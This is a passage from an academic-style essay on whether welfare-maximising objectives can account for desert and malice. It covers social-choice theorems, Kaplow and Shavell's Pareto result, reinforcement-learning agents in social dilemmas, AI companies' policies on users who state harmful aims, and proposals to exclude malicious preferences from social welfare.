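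| Objective | Satisfies anonymity | Satisfies anonymity if character is swapped too | Satisfies Pareto indifference | Prefers to treat Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weight of 1 for Ann, 0.5 for Ben | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of 1 for kind people, 0.5 for malicious people | No | Yes | Only if characters are the same in every outcome | Yes |
| Total welfare, minus 5 per attempted poisoning | Yes | Yes | No | No |

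An objective that ranks Ross's two worlds as he does must violate either anonymity or Pareto indifference, depending on how the worlds differ. If the same people are virtuous in both, happiness has passed from the virtuous to the vicious, and the objective violates anonymity. If each person is instead equally happy in both worlds but their characters differ, it violates Pareto indifference.

### The welfarism theorem

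Social choice theorists, who study how to combine facts about individuals into a ranking for a whole society, have a general result of this kind. Sen, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, published versions of it in 1977. It concerns a rule that takes in a description of a situation, including how well each person would fare in each possible outcome, and produces a complete and transitive ranking of the outcomes. There must be at least three outcomes, and the rule must meet these conditions:

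- Unlimited domain: the rule produces a ranking for every logically possible description.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone fares equally well in two outcomes, they rank equally.
- Binary independence: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the facts about those two outcomes, and not on facts about any others.

The theorem is that any such rule relies on a single fixed ranking of lists of welfare levels. To compare two outcomes in any situation, we need only look up their lists in that ranking.

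The original versions held all facts other than welfare constant, which makes it hard to see whether a rule uses them. Blackorby and colleagues let these facts vary. Their descriptions can include facts about society, such as whether the press is free, and about individuals, such as how long they live or whether they tend to work hard. Independence now covers all the facts about the two outcomes, so it does not stop a rule from taking character into account, but the conclusion still holds.

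Their proof can be adapted to Ann and Ben. Let x be the outcome in which Ann gets the dose and y the outcome in which Ben gets it. Suppose a rule ranks x above y when Ann is kind and Ben is malicious. The aim is to show that the rule must also rank x above y when Ann is malicious and Ben is kind.

1. Add two more outcomes to the situation. Outcome z has the same welfare levels as x, and w has the same levels as y, but in z and w Ann is malicious and Ben is kind. Unlimited domain means that the rule can rank all four, and independence means that x still ranks above y.
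2. By Pareto indifference, x ranks equally with z, and y ranks equally with w. So z ranks above w.
3. Now consider a situation in which z and w are unchanged, but the characters in x and y are reversed as well. By independence, z still ranks above w.
4. By Pareto indifference, x and z still rank equally, and so do y and w. So x ranks above y, although Ann is now the malicious one.
5. By independence, x ranks above y in every situation in which x and y have these features.

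A rule that always favours Ann can meet all the conditions, but a rule that favours whoever is kind cannot, because it would have to reverse its ranking if Ann and Ben exchanged characters. Blackorby and colleagues prove that if we also require the form of anonymity that swaps people's characters along with their welfare levels, and assume that anyone could have any character, the rule must satisfy ordinary anonymity, so it must treat all rearrangements of the same welfare levels as equally good.

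A defender of desert could reject unlimited domain. Blackorby and colleagues show why this assumption matters with a case of two people and four outcomes, in which one person is fat in some outcomes and thin in others. There are only two possible patterns of body shape, and no outcome has the same shapes under both. A rule could add up welfare under one pattern and give triple weight to the worse-off person under the other, and still satisfy Pareto indifference and independence. But limiting the domain like this wouldn't help a defender of desert much, because we can easily imagine the same people with the same welfare and different characters.

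Giving up independence is harder to justify. Without it, the rule could rank x above y in one situation and below y in another, even if the two situations matched in everything about x and y, including everyone's character and conduct.

The remaining condition, Pareto indifference, is enough by itself to make a ranking welfarist in the formal sense in a single situation, but this may mean very little. If the only outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the two have different welfare levels, so a doctor can choose entirely by which patient is kinder without violating the condition. When there are many outcomes, it becomes a strong requirement. Blackorby and colleagues defend it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Without this, they argue, we risk recommending changes that benefit nobody. Someone who thinks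 that Ben's attempt to poison Ann made the evening worse will not accept Goodin's idea, since the evening was not worse for anybody.

### When everyone would be better off

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard scholars of law and economics, tried to strengthen the case for Pareto indifference. They started from the Pareto principle that an outcome better for everyone is better overall, which is harder to reject than Pareto indifference. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2001) proves that an objective which gives independent weight to anything besides welfare will sometimes rank an outcome higher even though it is worse for everyone. The proof requires the objective to be continuous in at least one good, which means that a tiny change in how much of that good people have never makes the score jump.

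The proof starts with two outcomes that get different scores even though each person fares equally well in both. Such a pair must exist if the objective does not depend only on welfare. If everyone in the lower-scoring outcome gets a little more of something they want, such as money, they all fare better than in the other outcome. But if the objective is continuous, a small enough gift raises the score too little to close the gap, so the objective still ranks this outcome lower.

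Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10 in outcome A, and they deserve it. In outcome B each has 10.1, but the objective deducts 5 because the outcome is undeserved:

Score of A = 10 × 10 = 100

Score of B = 10 × 10.1 − 5 = 96

The objective picks A, although all ten people would be better off in B. It would keep picking A until B gave each person at least 0.5 more than A does. If the deduction were only 0.5, a gain of 0.05 each would offset it, but with any deduction, some gains would be too small to offset it.

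Kaplow and Shavell had in mind principles such as "punishments should fit the crime." Outcome B might result from a penal code that matches sentences to crimes badly but costs less to run. The savings would leave everyone slightly better off, including the people in prison.

The result allows the fixed weights of 1 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, because their weighted sum rises whenever both are better off. A negative weight for Ben violates the Pareto principle. With weights of 1 and −1, a change from (10, 0) to (11, 2) makes both patients better off but lowers the score from 10 to 9.

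Weights that depend on desert run into trouble when desert differs between outcomes. In one of Adler's examples, a person's contribution to the score is their desert level multiplied by the square root of their welfare:

| | Sofia's welfare | Sofia's desert | Gabriel's welfare | Gabriel's desert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 100 | 2 | 25 | 3 | 20 + 15 = 35 |
| Second outcome | 98 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 29.7 + 9.8 = 39.5 |

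Sofia and Gabriel are both worse off in the second outcome, but it has the higher score because the happier of the two is now also the more deserving. Adler shows that any other continuous ranking can also conflict with the Pareto principle when desert varies, if it gives priority to more deserving people and satisfies the form of anonymity that swaps desert too. Without continuity the conflict disappears, but desert can then do little more than break ties, so it would not help Ann if the medicine worked slightly better on Ben.

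Adler concludes that we should keep the Pareto principles and give up priority for the more deserving. But his argument covers only justice we can work out by comparing the options from each person's point of view, and he leaves open that retributive justice may be something else. Someone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer even if it benefits no one is probably not thinking of justice in Adler's sense.

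### Replies to Kaplow and Shavell

In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the proof for a single society, in which each person has one fixed utility function. But social choice theorists also expect welfarism to apply the same ranking of welfare levels in every possible society. Even if each society compared its own options by welfare alone, different societies might use different rankings, chosen partly because of facts other than welfare. The theorem rules this out only with extra assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

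Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed, but thought the point irrelevant to their purpose because the principles of fairness that interest policymakers and philosophers apply within one society. Someone who wants punishments to fit crimes will not be satisfied with a society that ignores the fit when it chooses between its own penal codes. Kaplow and Shavell also said they found the extra assumptions compelling.

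Kaplow and Shavell are right about punishment, but the comment matters more for Ann and Ben. Imagine one society in which Ann is always kind and has the larger weight, and another in which Ben is always kind and has the larger weight. Each society compares its own outcomes by welfare alone and never prefers one that is worse for everyone, yet character still determines who gets the medicine. The 2001 theorem does not rule out this arrangement. Excluding it requires the stronger conditions of the welfarism theorem.

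Chang's 2000 article offers another solution, a theory of fairness that gives priority to the Pareto principle. On this theory, an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it, and fairness matters only when people's interests conflict. The theory would support choosing B over A for the ten people, and could still support giving Ann the dose.

The simplest version of this idea can go round in a circle. Suppose that when interests conflict we prefer the deserved outcome, and that if both are deserved we prefer the higher total. Compare three outcomes for two people:

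| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Deserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Q | 10.1 | 10.1 | No |
| R | 10.5 | 9 | Yes |

Q is better than P because both people gain. R is better than Q because the two people's interests conflict and only R is deserved. P is better than R because both are deserved and P has the higher total. So each outcome is worse than one of the others. Chang describes two more careful objectives that respect the Pareto principle and still rank every outcome without cycles, but only by violating continuity and a form of independence. Chang accepts these violations because the two conditions would exclude many plausible moral theories.

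A desert theorist can also accept the proof and reject the Pareto principle. The theorem shows that we cannot combine the principle with a continuous objective that gives desert independent weight, but not which of the two we should give up. If some gains are bad because people do not deserve them, an outcome in which everybody has such gains may well be worse. Assuming otherwise presupposes that the desert theorist is wrong. Sen rejected the Pareto principle as a universal rule for a different reason. He argued that it can conflict with individual liberty, such as the right to read a book that others disapprove of. But he also thought there was something very central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer.

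Kaplow and Shavell object that violating the Pareto principle makes everyone worse off, including anyone fairness might be supposed to protect. This objection is strong against principles meant to protect people, but weaker against retribution, which need not aim to benefit anyone.

The desert theorist's reply is most convincing if all ten people in the example are like Ben and none of them deserves the extra 0.1. It is much less convincing if nine are like Ann and only one is like Ben, because choosing A would then take 0.1 from each of nine kind people to keep 0.1 from a malicious one.

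## Character that matters only through its effects

A utilitarian can object that the choice between Ann and Ben affects nobody else, so it leaves out the main reason to worry about malice, which is that malicious people hurt others. When such harm is possible, a welfare-only objective will often favour Ann. Bentham held that a disposition, like anything else, is good or bad according to its effects on the happiness of the community. On this view, Ben's malice is a reason to treat him differently if it makes harm more likely, or if treating him differently would lead people to behave better.

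### When Ben might hurt someone

Suppose the dose is worth 12 to Ben and 10 to Ann. If Ben recovers, there is a probability p that he will do harm of 30 to other people. If he stays ill, he will harm nobody. The expected totals are:

Ann gets the dose: 10

Ben gets the dose: 12 − 30p

The objective favours Ben only if 30p is below 2, so p must be below 1/15, or about 0.067. At p = 0.05, treating him has an expected total of 10.5, so he gets the dose. At p = 0.1, the total is 9, and Ann gets it. Her kindness can count in the same way. If she would help her neighbours after recovering, and this help is worth 3 on average, treating her has an expected total of 13, so she gets the dose even if Ben is certain to harm nobody.

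This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that welfare-only objectives ignore character altogether. In real life we can rarely be sure that a malicious person will do no harm, and in this example a 7% chance of harm is enough to change the decision.

But the calculation uses Ben's malice only as evidence about p, and other evidence about p would have the same effect. Suppose Ben were kind but a reckless driver, with a 10% chance of causing the same harm of 30. The total for treating him would again be 9, and he would lose the dose as the malicious Ben does. If the malicious Ben were also a gifted surgeon whose future operations were worth 20, the total for treating him would be 29 at p = 0.1, and he would get the dose instead of Ann.

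Facts about groups can also be evidence. If young men commit more violence than old women, a patient's age and sex affect the best estimate of p, and under the objective they would affect the patient's priority in the same way as malice. Many people who would put Ben last for being malicious would be appalled at putting him last for being a young man. A utilitarian can say that such a policy would cause resentment and fear, which also reduce welfare. That may be enough to rule out the policy, but it doesn't explain why malice seemed to be a different kind of reason from age or sex.

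### Desert as an incentive

The other part of the utilitarian reply concerns how people respond to rewards and penalties. Bentham thought all punishment is in itself an evil, and governments should use it only to prevent a greater one. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that a penalty should outweigh what the offender gains, and should be larger when the offender is less likely to face it. If a thief gains 10 from a theft and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than 20 to deter him. Sidgwick's utilitarian interpretation of desert applies the same reasoning to rewards.

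A hospital could reason this way about medicine. Suppose that each year it has ten doses and ten pairs of patients like Ann and Ben, and that none of the patients will hurt anyone after treatment. Treating the ten Bens is worth 120, while treating the ten Anns is worth 100. If all ten Bens have a record of violence, a rule that puts such patients last would reduce the total benefit by 20 a year. The rule would still be worth having if it became widely known and deterred one assault a year that would have done 30 in harm.

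This kind of rule responds to what people have done, so a malicious man who has never hurt anyone goes to the front of the queue, as does anyone who manages to hide what he did. The rule is also only one possible deterrent. If a fine would prevent the same assault at a cost of 5, the hospital should treat the Bens and leave deterrence to the courts. Someone who thinks that Ann deserves the dose more than Ben will not change their mind on learning that a fine would cost less.

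### Where the reply runs out

Suppose Ben is paralysed, and the medicine will stop his pain without letting him move. He would still love to hurt people, but he can't. With p at 0, treating him gives a total of 12, so he gets the dose. A utilitarian can accept this, since nobody suffers for it. But anyone who agreed with Ross about the two worlds will think that being paralysed doesn't make Ben any more deserving.

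Incentives also work only if they can affect later behaviour. Suppose Ann and Ben are both dying, the dose would ease one patient's last night, and nobody will ever learn who received it. Giving it to Ann can't encourage anyone to be kind. Game theorists face the same problem when two players know how many rounds they will play, because a punishment in the last round can't affect later behaviour. If both players expect no cooperation in the last round whatever happens, cooperating in the round before can't secure any later cooperation either, and the argument can continue back to the first round. A utilitarian might keep a general policy of favouring the kind, on the grounds that people who make exceptions in secret are usually found out. That reply is sensible for real hospitals, but it rejects the example's assumption that nobody will find out.

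Some failures come from how a designer writes the objective. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a harm of 30 that is certain to arrive 26 steps from now counts as about 1.9. That is less than the extra 2 that Ben gains from the medicine, so the objective favors treating him even though p is 1. An objective that stops counting after 25 steps would give the harm no weight. The utilitarian can easily fix this by counting later harm in full, although predicting that harm may be difficult.

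Harm that nobody observes is harder to correct for. Suppose Ben's real chance of hurting someone is 0.12, but only a third of the victims of people like him report the harm, so the hospital estimates his chance at 0.04. It expects a total of 10.8 from treating him, when the true figure is 8.4. The hospital has made a mistake by its own standards, because it chose the lower total when it wanted the higher one. Malicious people have good reason to conceal what they do, so such errors will tend to favour them.

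### Adding up payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple setting in which to see what a welfare-only objective does when it meets somebody who behaves badly. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs that Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, used for artificial agents, with the row player's payoff first:

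| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they could have had.

Now suppose a player's reward is the sum of both payoffs. If the other player cooperates, the reward is 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the other player defects, it is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. So the player cooperates whatever the other player does, even against a defector, when its own payoff is 0 and the defector's is 4.

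A smaller weight on the other player doesn't solve this. Let the reward be one's own payoff plus α times the other's, where α is a caring coefficient of the kind described earlier:

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3α > 4, so α > 1/3

Against a defector, cooperating is better if 4α > 1 + α, so α > 1/3

Cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the threshold is the same whatever the other player does. A player with a fixed coefficient above 1/3 cooperates with everyone, and one with a fixed coefficient below 1/3 defects against everyone. To cooperate only with cooperators, a player would need a coefficient that depends on what the other player does.

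These calculations cover a single round. Over many rounds, an agent that maximises the sum might have a reason to retaliate. Defecting against a defector lowers that round's total from 4 to 2, but if it persuades the other player to start cooperating, the total rises to 6 in every later round. This is a simple version of Bentham's case for punishment, and it depends on the other player responding to retaliation.

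### Pairs of learning agents

In an earlier study, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), pairs of agents learned by playing each other. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. The agents saw both players' last moves, began by acting at random, and gradually settled on whatever had earned them the most reward. They weighted future rewards with a discount factor of 0.9.

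The agents differed only in their reward functions:

- The selfish agent received its own payoff.
- The utilitarian agent received the sum of both payoffs.
- The "deontological" agent lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round.
- The kindness agent gained 5 points whenever it cooperated.
- The equality agent received more reward the closer the two payoffs were.
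- A mixed agent combined the rewards for kindness and equality.

In this study, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 1. Against a defector, cooperating gives the two players a combined 5 and defecting gives them 4, so cooperation again produces the higher total.

The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. When it played the utilitarian agent, it ended up exploiting its partner in all 100 runs, getting 4 points a round while its partner got 1. The deontological, kindness and mixed agents did just as badly against it. When any two of these four cooperative types played each other, they cooperated in every run and got 3 points each.

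The utilitarian agent could have gained by retaliating if the selfish agent had responded. But the selfish agent also defected in every run against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's previous move. An agent that keeps cooperating with tit-for-tat gets 3 points a round, while one that keeps defecting soon gets only 2. The selfish agent didn't learn this, so tit-for-tat's retaliation failed to make it cooperate even though the penalty was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

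Only the equality agent protected itself reliably. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between the two players' payoffs divided by their sum. Against a defector, cooperating gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, while defecting gives 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 1 and defecting gives 0.4. Its best move is therefore to match the other player, and in all 100 runs against the selfish agent, both players ended up defecting.

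If we treat payoffs as welfare, equality is also a welfare-only objective, so such objectives don't always leave an agent open to exploitation. But equality scores 2 points each as highly as 3 points each, which violates the Pareto principle, and two equality agents defected against each other in half of their runs. Equality agents also exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs. They stopped doing so when Tennant and colleagues extended the training to 50,000 rounds, so the exploitation came from unfinished learning.

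The amount of exploitation also depended on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so a selfish player does better to cooperate with someone who will defect. The selfish agent exploited the cooperative types in a little over half of the runs. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each player the highest payoff, it cooperated with them in more than 55% of runs. The selfish agent had the same reward function in both games, and a utilitarian would see this as support for changing people's incentives before worrying about their characters.

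### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

The agents in the pairwise study could not avoid partners who treated them badly, as people often can. In the 2024 study, sixteen agents chose their own partners. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round. Each run had 30,000 episodes, and the researchers did 20 runs. They reused the selfish agent and four of the cooperative or equality-seeking types, and added four anti-social types. One was rewarded for minimizing the total payoff, one for defecting against a partner who had cooperated last time, one for any defection, and one for unequal payoffs. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types.

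Choosing partners gives a utilitarian agent a way to respond to character. Playing a cooperator produces a total payoff of 6, and playing a defector produces 4, so the agent has a reason to seek out cooperators. If enough agents do this, defectors are chosen less often. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which partner selection led even a population of purely selfish agents to start cooperating.

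This pressure was weaker in the mixed populations. Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, where utilitarian or kindness agents were the majority. But selfish agents still mostly defected in nearly all the populations. In the majority-utilitarian population, their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training, while random moves alone would have produced 5%. Where selfish agents were the majority, they were not especially unpopular, despite how often they defected. Over the whole experiment, selfish and anti-social agents generally received higher payoffs than pro-social ones.

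Equality agents had more effect on the selfish ones. Where they were in the majority, the selfish agent learned to cooperate almost 40% of the time, about as often as the equality agents did. But the population as a whole cooperated less than any other with a pro-social majority, because two equality agents get the same reward whether they both defect or both cooperate.

The deontological agents learned to choose aggressive partners but still cooperated with them. They lost points only for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, so the safest partner was one who had just defected. Two of the anti-social types, the one rewarded for low total payoffs and the one rewarded for defecting, earned especially high payoffs in the population with a deontological majority. The deontological agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type in the study, though they scored well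 by their own rule.

Unlike the sum of payoffs, that rule considers the partner's conduct, but it still ended up rewarding the malicious. So including conduct somewhere in the formula isn't enough. The rule penalised mistreating cooperators, but gave no reward for choosing them and no reason to avoid anyone else.

The experiment could not test how agents respond to a partner's character itself, because they never saw it. A malicious agent that had happened to cooperate last time looked the same as a kind one. Past moves were only evidence of what a partner would do next, as Ben's record is for the hospital.

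### The same rewards in a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later used similar rewards to train a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They chose Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The model was given a description of the game, the payoffs and both players' last moves, then picked an action. The researchers called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not just repeat what it had already learned about the prisoner's dilemma. It trained against either tit-for-tat or another copy of itself that was also learning.

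After training on the sum of payoffs, the model cooperated regardless of its opponent's last move, as the one-round arithmetic predicts. Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to train a model out of a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the strategies carried over to other games of the same kind. However, the trainer must observe both players' payoffs to calculate the sum. Outside a game, the data may not include a victim's loss, and the reward will then be as high as if there had been no victim.

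*MoralReason* (2025) criticises this work for staying within specific games and for training only the model's choices, not its reasoning. It adds that the training and test games are so similar that success on the test is weak evidence that the model learned a general moral principle. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the model had learned utilitarianism. It matters less for the result about defectors, because that result follows from the payoffs, and a much larger model that maximised the same one-round sum would make the same choice. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) has since proposed combining rewards written in advance with reward models learned from data.

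### When a user states a harmful aim

AI companies face a version of the choice about Ben whenever a user asks a model for help and says they want to hurt someone. A company could have its model refuse because it treats the user's aim as evidence that harm will follow, or because it thinks someone with that aim deserves less help.

OpenAI's explanations mostly concern harm. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first draft of OpenAI's behaviour document in 2024, gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A security company might want some to train software that detects them, while scammers would use them to steal. The emails could be identical in both cases, but the consequences would differ.

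Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for sample phishing emails. Of these, 990 work in security and would each gain 1 unit of welfare from an answer, while ten are scammers who would each do 50 units of harm. Answering everyone is worth 990 − 500 = 490. If one of them writes that the emails are for emptying pensioners' bank accounts, that person is almost certainly a scammer, and answering that request is worth about −50. The stated aim raises the probability of harm from 1% to nearly 100%, and an assistant with a welfare-only objective would refuse for that reason alone.

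The October 2025 version of the document similarly lists harm from simply following a user's or developer's instructions as one kind of risk, alongside mistakes in carrying out a task (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is instructions for self-harm. The person who asks for these is also the one they would injure, so it makes little sense to see a refusal as something the user deserves.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes even closer to the calculation. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are too dangerous to answer even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small. A rule based on what people deserve would give no reason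 to help those malicious senders.

The same constitution says that clear ill intent can be a reason to refuse help that Claude would otherwise give. Claude may explain how to reset a bank password, but not to a user who wants to steal money from their grandmother's account. Preventing harm may not be the only reason to refuse, since the thief could probably easily find the instructions elsewhere. Many people would also say that one shouldn't take part in a theft, even if it will happen anyway. But that reason concerns the helper's own conduct and doesn't imply that the thief's welfare counts for less.

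None of this makes the documents welfare-only objectives. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. Deciding which users deserve help would involve at least as much moral judgement. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, the new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, but not desert.

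We can tell the two kinds of reason apart by supposing that the would-be thief also has a headache and wants to know how much paracetamol is safe to take. The answer wouldn't help anyone steal, so the risk of theft gives the model no reason to withhold it. Someone who thinks malicious people deserve less welfare would have at least some reason to let the headache continue.

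## Changing what counts as welfare

Anyone who doesn't want to count Ben's enjoyment of other people's misfortunes can still add up welfare with equal weights, but change what counts as welfare. The obvious change is to exclude malicious satisfaction, which is pleasure in another being's suffering or the fulfilment of a desire for it. Some philosophers would also include virtue as a part of welfare.

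### Deleting malice from the sum

Harsanyi gave the best-known version of the exclusion of antisocial preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982). He defined welfare by people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind, because the preferences shown in behaviour may reflect mistakes, carelessness or strong emotion. If Ben wants to hurt a neighbour only because he believes a false rumour, this correction removes the wish. It doesn't remove sadism, because a sadist may know all the facts and reason well. Harsanyi therefore also left all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, out of social utility.

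To see what the second step does, write each person's utility as their own welfare plus a multiple of everyone else's:

uᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ·wⱼ

The multiple bᵢⱼ is positive if person i wants j to do well, zero if i doesn't care, and negative if i wants j to do badly. We can carry out Harsanyi's exclusion by setting every negative multiple to 0.

Suppose a crowd of n spectators wants one victim to suffer, and the victim's welfare falls from 0 to −100. Each spectator has a multiple of −0.01 for the victim, so each spectator's utility rises by 1. The total changes by:

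Before deletion: −100 + n

After deletion: −100

With 150 spectators, the torture raises total welfare by 50 before their gains are deleted, so the objective favours it. After deletion, the torture lowers the total by 100, however large the crowd is.

A milder reform would count the malicious desires at half strength. Each spectator would then add 0.5, so 150 of them would no longer outweigh the victim, but 300 would. Any discount short of complete exclusion only raises the number of spectators needed to outweigh the victim.

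The utilitarian R. M. Hare answered examples of this kind differently. He thought that no real persecutors have desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering, and that our intuitions about fantastic cases are unreliable. But the result here comes from the number of spectators, whose individual desires are very weak, and a large crowd hostile to one victim is realistic.

### Reasons for leaving it out

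Harsanyi argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of malice. He added that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, except for the part of their personality that holds the hostile feelings. Ben would therefore still have a claim to medicine, food and company, but not to seeing others suffer.

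This argument is hard to reconcile with another of Harsanyi's principles, preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for that person. If Ben truly wants his neighbour to suffer, the principle implies that the suffering is good for Ben. Harsanyi can only say that nobody else has any reason to promote this good. He also admitted that he had no satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate.

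Goodin's *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, looks for reasons to ignore malicious preferences within the malicious person's own preferences. Some people wish they were less spiteful, so officials who ignore their spite are following a preference those people have about their own preferences. People might also agree to give up their hostile wishes if everyone else does the same. Goodin also argues that a sadist finds kicking a man more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. He infers that the sadist has an implied preference for public policy to respect that dignity.

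None of these arguments covers every sadist. A contented sadist doesn't want to change, and a member of a secure majority gains little from mutual restraint. The argument about dignity doesn't prove enough, because a sadist can enjoy humiliating a man whom most people respect even if the law permits the humiliation. Goodin's justifications also include Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy, the only one that doesn't depend on what else the sadist wants.

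Goodin gives a good reason to filter preferences instead of relying on rights. A right against torture blocks the outcome, but officials may still have weighed the crowd's wishes before the right stopped them. Goodin thinks that weighing those wishes at all is disrespectful to the victim, and a filter excludes them from the start.

### External preferences and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a much broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, and argued that only personal preferences should count. Dworkin's example was a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black students. The applicant may have a personal preference for the policy, because it leaves fewer competitors,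 and an external one, because he despises Black people. Dworkin would discard the external preference, along with those that come from affection, such as a wish that one's friends get more than strangers.

Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them looks more like undercounting, since people who care a great deal about others would have less say than people who care only about themselves. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

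Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives the argument a precise form. In a society of two people, person 1 cares only about his own welfare, while person 2's utility is her own welfare plus half of his:

| | Welfare of 1 | Welfare of 2 | Total welfare | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 10 |
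| State y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher in x, but total utility is higher in y because it counts person 1's welfare one and a half times, once for himself and half again because person 2 cares about him. Ng thinks society should choose x, since total welfare already counts person 1's welfare in full.

The same calculation works for any number of people. When we add up everyone's utilities, each person's welfare has a weight of 1 plus the sum of the multiples everyone else applies to it. In the crowd example, the 150 multiples of −0.01 add up to −1.5, so the victim's weight is −0.5, which is why a loss of 100 appeared as a gain of 50.

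This also shows a defect in deleting only the negative multiples. If Ann has ten friends, each with a multiple of 0.1 for her, her weight is 2, while a person with no friends has a weight of 1. The rule would often favour kind people, because others tend to like them, but it would favour a charming and malicious man just as much, and it would not help a kind person whom nobody knows. According to Ng, Harsanyi later wanted to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

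Ng thinks this goes too far, because it ignores the difference between caring about someone's welfare and having one's own welfare affected by what happens to them. Suppose a lottery will decide whether S or M dies. S has no close friends, but M has many relatives who would grieve. Their grief is a loss of welfare for them, so it should count, and counting it does not count M's own welfare twice. Ng calls this the "minding" effect. Ng would leave out only the "concerning" effect, which is a preference about other people's welfare that goes beyond any effect on one's own.

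To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. One gives you a life of 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will lose your memory either way, so you can't feel guilty later. Ng says most people would press the second button, although it gives them less happiness.

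This view leaves both malicious and altruistic wishes out of the sum. But if M's enemies would rejoice at her death, their joy is a feeling, just as her relatives' grief is, so Ng's rule counts it. Ng does allow that it may be best in practice to ignore some such feelings because counting them has side effects.

### Malice, rivalry and anger

A designer who wants to delete only malice has to recognise it. Suppose Ann envies Ben, and her utility falls by 0.2 for each unit of welfare by which he is ahead of her:

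u = w(Ann) − 0.2 × (w(Ben) − w(Ann)) = 1.2·w(Ann) − 0.2·w(Ben)

Dividing the function by 1.2 gives w(Ann) − w(Ben)/6, which ranks outcomes the same way. So if Ann minds being behind, she makes the same choices as she would if she were content with her own position but wanted Ben to suffer, with a multiple of −1/6. Harsanyi would exclude both motives, since his list includes envy. Excluding such a motive is harder to accept for an athlete whose pleasure in a gold medal depends on others not having one.

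We can separate these motives by asking what the person would want if the facts changed. A runner who only wants to beat Ben would be just as pleased if Ben didn't mind losing, while a malicious runner would be disappointed. However, the two may behave the same way in every race they actually run.

This is a serious problem for a machine that learns what people want by watching them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes such machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell builds on Harsanyi's preference autonomy and follows him in wanting machines to disregard sadism, but he is more hesitant about envy. The AI researcher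 Alex Turner, on the blog TurnTrout, summarises the proposal as adding up everyone's preferences, while perhaps giving less weight to motives such as envy. Since envy and sadism can produce the same choices, a machine that treats them differently needs evidence of people's reasons as well as their choices.

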